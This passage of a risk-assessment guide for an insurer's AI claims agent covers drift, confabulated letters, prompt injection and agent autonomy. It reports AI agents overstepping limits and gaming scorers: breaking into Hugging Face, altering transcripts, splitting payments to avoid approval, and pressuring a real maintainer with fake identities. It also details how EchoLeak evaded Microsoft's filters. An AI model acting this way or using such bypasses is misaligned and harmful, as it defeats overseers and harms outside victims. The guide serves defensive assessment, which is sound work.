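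The study shows that the model was much less useful at Michigan than its developer's figures suggested. It doesn't show that the model declined, because it covers one health system over less than a year. Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and got 0.65, with very large differences between sites. The mix of patients seems to explain some of these differences. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions.

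Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own patients. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version at the same sites. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with each site's own threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

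The insurer has a similar problem with its supplier's accuracy figures. If the supplier tested the model against the amounts other insurers paid, every overpayment would count as a correct answer. The insurer should test the model on its own claims, using its own definition of a wrong decision.

### When correct answers arrive late

A hospital can usually tell by the end of a stay whether a patient had sepsis. The insurer may wait six months for an appeal or a fraud investigation to finish. Nobody checks most payments of up to $1,000, so the insurer never learns the correct answer for those.

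Many organisations have difficulty measuring wrong outputs and declining accuracy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Functionality covers whether a system still works as intended, and the difficulties there include setting a baseline, detecting drift and finding reliable correct answers to check outputs against. One paper the report cites describes such answers as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

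The report records what practitioners and researchers find difficult. Rao and colleagues didn't measure how common each difficulty is or test any remedies, and they describe best practice in this area as still at an early stage. An assessor can cite the report to show that late answers are a recognised problem, but has to design their own solution.

Part of the solution is to compare claims of the same age. Suppose customers have appealed against 60 of September's 10,000 decisions by the end of October, and the insurer has upheld 30 of those appeals. The insurer should record the other decisions as unknown rather than report an error rate of 0.3%, because most of the correct answers are still missing. It should also compare September's appeals after one month with those of earlier months at the same point.

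Appeals will never reveal overpayments, so the insurer also needs handlers to decide a random sample of claims themselves. The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real decline from chance. Among 200 claims, a rise in the error rate from 3.9% to 5.3% would increase the expected number of errors from about 8 to 11, which could easily be chance. Among 1,000 claims, the expected number would rise from 39 to 53, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 checks take about 170 hours, roughly a month's work for one handler. The insurer could spread the checks over five months, but would discover the decline later.

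Handlers should make these decisions before they see the agent's answer, or it may influence them. The second sepsis study had a related problem, because its definition of sepsis depended partly on whether clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders, and the patient would then count as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates at the four sites hadn't changed noticeably since the new version arrived.

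The sample should also record each customer's district, age and other relevant details where the insurer may lawfully use them. The overall error rate can hold steady while the agent gets worse for one group and better for another. Poretschkin and colleagues' catalogue lists "control of dynamics" as a risk area under both fairness and reliability, so a single fairness test before launch isn't enough.

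Other signals are available sooner. The insurer can calculate the stability index every week, both for incoming claims and for the agent's decisions, such as the shares of claims it refuses, pays in full and pays in part. It can also track the average payment and the number of complaints. None of these measures accuracy, but they can show where to take a larger sample. Customer surveys are a weak substitute. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

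### False statements in fluent text

The agent also writes a letter explaining each decision, and the letter can be wrong even when the decision is right. For example, the agent might correctly refuse a claim for a leak that began before the policy did, but cite an exclusion clause that doesn't exist. This kind of hallucination, which NIST calls "confabulation", can occur without drift, even on a model's first day. A language model builds sentences from words that are likely to follow one another, without checking them against the policy document, so an invented clause can read exactly like a real one.

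The decision error rate leaves out these mistakes, so the insurer has to count them separately, for example by splitting each letter into factual statements and checking each one against the policy and the claim file. If a letter contains ten statements and each has a 1% chance of being false, about 9.6% of letters contain at least one false statement (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 960 letters a month. This assumes that the errors are independent. If they tend to occur together in the same letters, fewer customers will receive a false statement, but some will receive several.

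If the agent has to give a clause number and quote the wording, a simple program can check the quotation against the policy. This would catch an invented clause but not a real clause that doesn't apply to the claim.

Some organisations use a second language model as a judge, because people can't read every letter. The judge needs testing too. Suppose it correctly flags 70% of the 960 letters that contain a false statement and mistakenly flags 5% of the other 9,040. It would flag 1,124 letters, fairly close to the true 960. But 452 of those letters would be fine, and 288 letters with false statements would go out unnoticed. The insurer can find such errors only by having people check a sample of the letters the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

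IBM warns that false output can also enter later work and spread. If the agent copies the invented clause into its notes on the customer, a later refusal based on those notes would fall under learning risk.

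## Integration risk: connections to data, tools, suppliers and people

Tests on old claims measure how well the model estimates damage, but they leave out most of what the claims agent uses in daily operation, such as the database link and customers' attachments. To find failures there, the assessor has to examine the agent's connections one at a time.

### Tracing the connections

For each connection, the assessor records what enters and who can write it, what the agent may read or change, where the output goes and who relies on it.

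| Connection | What enters, and who writes it | What the agent may do | Where the output goes, and who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims inbox | Emails, photographs and invoices, from anyone who has the address | Read | Into the agent's decision |
| Customer database | Policy and claims records, from the insurer's staff | Read any customer's record, change none | Into the decision and the letter |
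| Notes on customers | The agent's own earlier notes | Read and write | Into later decisions about the same customer |
| Payment system | Confirmation that a payment went through | Pay up to $1,000 at a time, with no daily limit | To the customer's bank; the finance team relies on the totals |
| Letters | Nothing | Write the text | To the customer, who uses it to decide whether to appeal |
| Handlers' queue | A handler's approval or refusal | Recommend payments above $1,000 | To the handler |
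| Model supplier | New versions of the model | Send claim files out, if the supplier hosts the model | Every decision depends on it |

The assessor should fill in this table from account permissions and logs, because the running system may differ from its design documents. Tracing ten closed claims from the first email to the final letter takes little effort and can reveal connections that nobody mentioned.

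Some dangers appear only when the assessor compares rows. Anyone can write to the inbox that the claims agent reads, and the agent can open every customer's record and send letters outside the company. Willison (2025), who writes about software and AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Sending letters only to the address on file would help, but a customer who planted the malicious text could still receive another customer's details at their own address. The agent can also make payments, so an attacker could profit without stealing any data.

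### How an attachment can act as a command

Before the claims agent decides anything, its software joins the insurer's instructions, the customer's email, the invoice text and the policy record into one long input. Current agents generally work this way, according to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The model predicts likely words from the whole input, with no fixed distinction between commands and information. Training makes it likely to follow the insurer's instructions, but it may also follow a sentence in the invoice that reads like an instruction. Planting such a sentence is called "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker never operates the system and only leaves text where the system will read it.

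*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) warns that injected text may be invisible to a human reader. Images can also carry it, so a photograph of a damaged ceiling deserves the same suspicion as an invoice.

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent separation and may never have one. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using authority the outsider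 lacks. For example, a customer who can't instruct an insurer's bank to pay a claim might trick the insurer's AI claims agent into doing so.

Prompt injection is an integration risk because the harmful instruction arrives through a connection. An agent that breaks its limits without a planted instruction is an autonomy risk, and planted text that stays in the agent's notes is a learning risk.

### The EchoLeak vulnerability

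Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked.

In the demonstration, the email contained instructions worded like ordinary requests to the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. It put confidential details into the web address of an image, and the employee's software sent them to the attacker when it tried to load the image. The employee didn't click anything, and Copilot's answer didn't mention the email.

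Microsoft had defended against several of these steps with a filter for injected instructions, a filter that removed links to outside sites, and a list of approved sites from which images could load. The researchers got past all three, the last through a Microsoft service that was on the approved list.

Microsoft told Goldman (2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*) that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers and that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft first tried to fix it in April, then found related problems in May. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that the fix took five months in total, which he considered very slow for a flaw of this kind. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May, which would make it closer to four months.

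In GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, Microsoft scores the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. NIST's database scores it at 7.5, partly because NIST did not count effects beyond Copilot itself. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit, but the evidence is a demonstration by researchers against a product in use. An assessor can cite that demonstration to show that this kind of theft is possible in a well-defended product, but not to estimate how often it happens.

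Ravia also claims that, as far as Aim knew, neither administrators' settings nor changes in users' behaviour could have prevented the attack. Aim sold protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in saying this. Microsoft says its defences include settings that stop Copilot from summarising files with certain labels. Those would presumably have reduced what an attacker could steal, even if they couldn't have stopped the attack.

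Researchers have continued to find flaws in Copilot. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes SearchLeak, which also used prompt injection. It could expose emails, files and one-time login codes, but only if the victim clicked a link.

### How often hijacking works

NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for prompt injection that makes an agent carry out harmful actions. For tests published in January 2025, it used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. The agent receives a legitimate task, such as summarising emails, and comes across text planted by an attacker while doing it. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

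The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, then one of the best at resisting these attacks. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using one group of tasks to develop them and another to test them. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. Both figures are for the same model, so the difference shows how much better an attack can work when somebody designs it for its target. If the insurer's supplier reports a low success rate, the assessor should ask whether the testers used only attacks that were already public.

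Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. On five harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have brought the rate to almost 100%. The increase was probably smaller because some tasks were much harder to bring about than others, as NIST's results for each task show. Repeated attempts would take a fraudster little effort, since each one needs only another claim.

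*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These much lower rates are not directly comparable with NIST's 81%, which is for the best attack its team could find. The competition's figures include every failed attempt by every participant. The competition was easier than a real attack in that participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, but harder in that the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened in nearly all scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and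 they did not test attackers who adapt over several turns.

Even a 0.5% success rate matters when attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, a fraudster who made 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

The insurer can't assume that a more capable model will be safer. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models did not consistently resist attacks better, and that attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones. The models in the study date from 2025, but the organisers have repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The assessor should ask the supplier for results on the version the insurer uses.

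### What conventional controls cover

An IT security team already has controls that limit some of this risk.

| Control | What it handles | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (giving an account only the access its task requires) | An agent that can open one customer's record can't leak everybody's | A hijacked agent can still misuse the access it needs |
| Input validation | Malware, wrong file types, letters in a field meant for numbers | Ordinary sentences that the model may treat as instructions |
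| Supplier review | Outages, data breaches, where the supplier stores data | Resistance to hijacking and changes in the model's behaviour, unless somebody adds the questions |

Reddy and Gujral match each step of EchoLeak to standard security controls, including input validation, least privilege and limits on where data can flow. Microsoft filed the flaw under a general category for injection attacks, so a team that already tracks vulnerabilities could record it without creating a new one. But the usual remedy for injection, keeping commands and data apart, isn't available inside a language model.

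Microsoft divides defences into those that guarantee a particular attack will fail and those that only make it less likely to succeed. Filters are in the second group, as are markings that show the model which text came from outside. Such defences are still worth having. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft (2026) extended its email filtering to quarantine messages with instructions aimed at AI assistants. But an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and David C advises organisations to be wary of any product claimed to "stop" prompt injection. Microsoft advises developers to assume that injection will happen and design systems to contain it.

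Restrictions on what the agent can do are more dependable, because they work even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion: a model should have only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing. For example, a customer can see their own policy and submit a claim, so an agent that has just read that customer's invoice could do both, but couldn't open other records or make a payment.

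The insurer could apply the rule by dividing the work. One model would read the attachments and fill in a short form with the type of damage, the date and the invoice total. Ordinary software would then check the form against the policy and make the payment. A sentence planted in an attachment could still inflate the total on one claim, but it couldn't give access to another customer's record. The process would be less flexible, because the form would leave out details that sometimes matter, such as a builder's explanation of why a repair was unusually difficult.

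A daily limit would also help. The agent normally pays about $133,000 a day, so a limit of $200,000 would leave an attacker at most about $67,000 on a typical day. Genuine claims could reach the limit after a storm, so a manager would need authority to raise it.

A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions two kinds of measure. Organisations already apply least privilege, which limits an agent to the access it needs, and some also use newer methods such as an instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank its operator's instructions above other text. For the claims agent, the insurer should restrict access to records and payments first, because those limits don't depend on how the model interprets an invoice.

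### Errors across several steps

Connections also fail when nobody attacks them. Suppose the agent makes five calls to other software for each claim: it fetches the email, opens the attachment, looks up the policy, makes the payment and sends the letter. If each call works 99% of the time, the chance that all five work is:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.951

All five calls succeed for 95.1% of claims, so about 490 of the 10,000 claims each month have at least one failed call. If the agent made 20 calls per claim, about 1,820 claims would have one.

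This calculation assumes that the calls fail independently and that the system doesn't recover from a failure, and neither is likely to be exactly true. If one overloaded server caused all the failures, they might fall on the same 100 claims. If no claim had more than one failure, the total would be 500. Dependence between the calls can therefore make the true figure much lower than 490, but only slightly higher.

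Retrying failed calls can make a larger difference. If the software retried each failed call once, and the retry also had an independent 99% chance of working, only about 5 claims a month would still have a failure. In a long outage, though, the retry would fail too. Retrying a payment is also risky, because the first payment may have gone through even if the confirmation didn't arrive. The payment system should check the claim number and refuse to pay the same amount twice.

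The software can repeat a failed call only if it detects the failure. A timeout is easy to detect, but a call that returns another customer's policy looks like a success. The insurer can catch some of these errors with simple checks, such as comparing the name and policy number on the claim with those on the record.

The 490 claims shouldn't be added to the 390 wrong decisions in the baseline for model risk. Many of the 490 would only be late, and some of the 390 may have come from a faulty link. When handlers find a wrong decision in their sample, they should check what the agent received before they blame the model.

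### Dependence on one supplier

The insurer relies on one company for the model behind every decision, and only that company can fix any weakness in the model.

Customers may be able to do little about such a weakness, as EchoLeak shows. Companies using Copilot depended on Microsoft to fix the flaw, and for months they didn't know it existed. According to Microsoft's notice *CVE-2026-42824*, a command-injection flaw in Copilot again required no action from users. This is convenient, but it also means customers can't speed up the repair or test it in advance.

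The insurer should therefore add some questions to its supplier review:

- How much notice does the supplier give before it changes or withdraws a version, and can the insurer stay on the old one while it tests the new one?
- Who has tried to hijack the model, and did they write new attacks for it?
- How soon does the supplier tell customers about a weakness it hasn't yet fixed?

A second supplier would reduce the damage from an outage or a sudden withdrawal. It gives less protection against hijacking, because some attacks in the competition worked across several families of models. The insurer would also have to test the second model on its own claims before relying on it.

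The other fallback is for people to handle the claims. At ten minutes each, 10,000 claims would take about 1,670 hours a month, the work of roughly ten full-time handlers. If the insurer has cut its claims team since it introduced the agent, it may no longer have that many people who know the work. The assessor should record how many claims the remaining staff could handle and which ones they would take first.

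### Staff who approve without checking

Payments above $1,000 need a handler's approval, which protects the insurer only if the handler examines the claim. A handler who has seen the agent make 50 sensible recommendations in a row has some reason to trust the next one, and may approve it after a glance.

Workload can make it almost unavoidable that handlers approve payments without reading the files. Suppose they approve 300 large payments a month and need ten minutes to read each file, which adds up to 50 hours of work. If their manager allows ten hours, they can't read most of the files, however conscientious they are. The assessor should compare the time handlers spend on each approval with the time a proper check takes.

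Hijacking makes a quick approval more dangerous. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users usually see only an agent's final answer, and that a hijacked agent may invent a plausible explanation for what it did. Logs may record what it actually did, but they are often too long and complicated for a person to check. A handler who reads only the agent's summary could approve the payment the attacker wanted. The approval screen should therefore show the original invoice and photographs first, and show the agent's recommendation only after the handler has entered an amount.

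Microsoft relies on human approval where it can't sufficiently detect or limit an attack by other means, and acknowledges that this makes products less convenient to use. The company says human approval can be very effective, but the insurer needs evidence from its own staff.

The insurer can get this evidence by adding test claims with known errors to the handlers' queue and making sure the payment system never pays them. If handlers catch 30 of 50 such errors, their catch rate is 60%, although with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. If 12 of the 300 large payments each month are wrong, about five would still go out at a 60% catch rate. The insurer should use the measured rate to calculate the residual risk, because having an approval step doesn't show how many errors it stops.

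## Autonomy risk: goal misalignment and uninstructed actions

The claims agent can also break the insurer's rules even when nobody has planted an instruction and every connection works. Suppose it splits an $1,800 claim into two $900 payments to avoid approval, as in the earlier example. The payment system records two ordinary payments within the limit. The assessor has to find out why the agent split the claim before the insurer can prevent a repeat.

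### Three causes of an unwanted action

- *An ambiguous instruction.* The insurer told the agent that it "may pay up to $1,000 without approval", meaning $1,000 for each claim. The agent followed the other possible reading, $1,000 for each payment.
- *A flawed measure of success.* The insurer scores the agent on how many claims it settles within a day. Waiting for a handler lowers the score, and splitting the payment avoids the wait. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend, without doing the task properly.
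- *A goal learned in training that differs from the intended one.* The supplier's training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, including some in which it had got round a restriction. The model learned to get round restrictions in general, so it splits payments even when the instruction is clear and nobody measures speed.

Each of these can produce goal misalignment, a difference between what a system's behaviour tends to bring about and what its operators intended. Calling that tendency a "goal" doesn't imply that the system wants anything.

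The insurer can find the cause by changing one thing at a time on a copy of the agent that can't pay real money. It first rewrites the instruction to say "$1,000 in total for each claim". If the splitting continues, it also removes the speed target. If the agent still splits payments, the most likely remaining cause is a tendency learned in training, and the insurer will need either a limit in the payment software or a different model. If the tendency came from the insurer's own quarterly retraining, the assessor should enter it under learning risk, because the training data needs correcting.

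The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar change when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated computer networks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

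Ambiguous instructions may explain some of this behaviour, but they can't explain all of it. According to Help Net Security, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI reworded the instructions to limit the task to named local systems.

### Rating autonomy by permission and reversibility

An assessor also needs to know how much freedom the agent has, which people often confuse with how capable the model is. An organisation can give a very capable system little freedom, just as an experienced employee may still need approval to spend money.

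Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rate the two separately. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and wrote the framework for its internal reviews. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Permission has five levels of its own:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
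|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out a single task when someone asks | Run the work themselves and correct errors |
| A2 | Give advice | Decide and act |
| A3 | Carry out several steps, with approval, a way to undo them or another safeguard | Supervise |
| A4 | Pursue a goal without approval of each step, including steps nobody can undo | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
| A5 | Make operating decisions within a policy | Set the policy |

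The assessor rates the agent's capability first, because it sets the highest level of permission that makes sense. The organisation then decides whether to allow that much, based on the possible damage, who would be accountable and whether it could reverse the agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes people can undo because the system keeps every earlier version, with an agent that controls an industrial chemical process, whose actions people can't undo.

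The claims agent probably has capability C4, since it can handle a claim from the first email to payment. Its permission varies by action, so a single rating would be misleading.

| Action | Permission | Can the insurer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays up to $1,000 | A4 | Only if the customer returns the money |
| Recommends a payment above $1,000 | A2 | Yes, the handler can refuse |
| Refuses a claim | A4 | Usually only if the customer appeals |
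| Writes a note on a customer | A4 | It can delete the note, but must also find any decisions based on it |

Handlers approve large payments, but that doesn't make the whole system "supervised". If 300 of the 10,000 monthly claims lead to such a payment, the other 9,700 go through without a handler. The insurer could bring small payments down to A3 by holding each one for a day, so that it could cancel a bad payment without having to approve every good one. Customers would wait longer, and the hold would help only if a person or a program examined the payments during that day.

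*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) also scores risk one action at a time and suggests sending high-scoring actions to a person. It uses a language model for much of the scoring, although the paper acknowledges that such models can't evaluate risk reliably by themselves. The insurer's four actions are few enough for a person to score.

A permission level records what an agent is permitted to do, but the agent may be able to do more. The insurer permits $1,000 per claim, but its software doesn't limit the number of $1,000 payments. The assessor should therefore add to each row what the software prevents. If it prevents nothing, the worst case depends on what the agent is capable of doing.

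### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It meant each agent to work alone and without open internet access, but the agents communicated with one another and reached the internet. Without being told to, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained access to credentials and limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

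At OpenAI's invitation, two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

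Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, so they tried to learn how it worked, and this search led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

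OpenAI says the agents tried to find or steal solutions, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted information about the scorer. Both motives fit reward hacking. An ambiguous instruction is a weaker explanation, because the agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined partly because they expected the research to help other agents cheat too.

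OpenAI's report also contains evidence of a tendency learned in training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools couldn't set the time. The agent took control of more of the computer than the task allowed, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. This would be expected if training had taught the model to get round restrictions, but OpenAI did not report retraining the model without those rewards to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's own analysis.

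METR's work had other limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000.

The incident doesn't show how often a commercial agent would attack another company. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI's production instructions and software reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100, though outsiders have not confirmed that figure.

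Some of the conditions could still occur at an insurer. A claims agent may face a task it can't finish properly, such as a claim with no invoice and a customer who doesn't reply. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and they worked for longer. The insurer should let its agent stop, for example by marking the claim "unresolved" and passing it to a handler, without lowering the agent's score.

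The insurer should also keep records that the agent can't change. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but either way, the insurer should count payments from the bank's records, not the agent's own log.

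Records help only if someone acts on them. On 27 June, before the break-in, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The break-in ended on 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had a similar incident in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using agents based on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

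In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

The rate is 10 ÷ 122, or 8.2%. The 19 actions should not be divided by 122, because most came from one connected line of activity. With so few runs, chance alone could have changed the result considerably. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% range of about 4.5% to 14.4%.

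An overall rate also hides large differences between models. The breakdown by model below can be derived from AISI's figures because both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

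If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the total would probably have been higher, although no model would have behaved differently.

An assessor can't use 8.2%, or any figure in its range, as the likelihood that a deployed agent will take an unsanctioned action. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and the agents' task was to break into a simulated network. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within its intended scope. The range reflects only chance variation, so it doesn't correct for these conditions. The formula also assumes the runs were independent, but some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

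These conditions don't make 8.2% a safe upper limit either. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. An insurer's agent has a less provocative task, but it processes 10,000 claims a month, so even a far lower rate could produce some unauthorised actions.

According to AISI, the agents behaved this way partly because they had a difficult goal and kept looking for ways to reach it, and partly because nobody had explicitly told them not to deceive people. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training. However, some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

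Later experiments make it harder to blame unclear instructions. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier actions, edited to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out, and it wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the target was simulated.

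Anthropic also restarted the task from one point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays started from a situation that had already led to an attack once, so the 83% is weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would get into that situation. The comparison between models is more useful. An insurer whose supplier offers several models should test each in the same difficult situations.

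### What counts as an "SI control incident"

An organisation deciding how to record an unauthorised action can use the definition of an "SI control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published on 16 October 2026. Such an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls or measures must serve to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight, and they can be implicit. An agent's deception of a customer may therefore count as an incident even if no written rule forbids it.

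The document distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the harm, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys a prompt injection, or an attacker has built a hidden trigger into the model, the document treats the action as instructed. The distinction matches the one between autonomy risk and integration risk. The definition would probably sort events at the insurer like this:

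| Event | SI control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent splits an $1,800 payment to avoid approval | Yes, if the insurer considers it significant | Nobody directed it, and it defeats a control |
| The agent tries to split the payment, but the software refuses | Near-miss | A control incident was foreseeable |
| The agent obeys a hidden sentence in an invoice | No | A fraudster directed the action |
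| The agent misreads a photograph and offers too much | No | It made a mistake within its permitted task |

The document leaves a common severity scale for future work, so the insurer has to define "significant" itself. For example, it could count every claim on which the agent paid more than $1,000 in total without approval.

The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says the practices may also apply to firms that deploy them. It is voluntary, but lawyers writing in The National Law Review expect its definitions to influence contracts and insurance questionnaires. The insurer may therefore soon have to report the number of its control incidents to its own insurers.

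TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that the NIST document neglects the organisations that agents harm. Its author co-founded Mitiga, a security vendor, and so has a commercial interest in how companies respond to such incidents. By the article's count, about half of the incidents that AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, and none of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The article also criticises the document for excluding prompt injection and models with hidden triggers.

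The objection about the audience is stronger than the one about the definition. Hugging Face's case meets the definition, but most of the advice is for the company running the agents. Excluding prompt injection matters less, because a victim can still report the event as a cybersecurity incident. It would cause a problem only if a firm counted control incidents alone and concluded that its agent had been safe, so the insurer should count both kinds of incident.

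The insurer should follow the article's recommendation to check how long it keeps records of what outside agents do on its systems, because it may learn of an incident months later. OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach 84 days after it happened, and many organisations delete logs after 90 days.

### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose the insurer gives the claims agent 300 test claims and finds no unauthorised action. This is good news, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the agent broke a rule on 1% of claims, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row would be:

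0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the true failure rate were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failure in 300 tests. By the usual 95% standard, 300 clean tests can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of clean tests.

| Clean tests | Highest rate the tests allow | Claims a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
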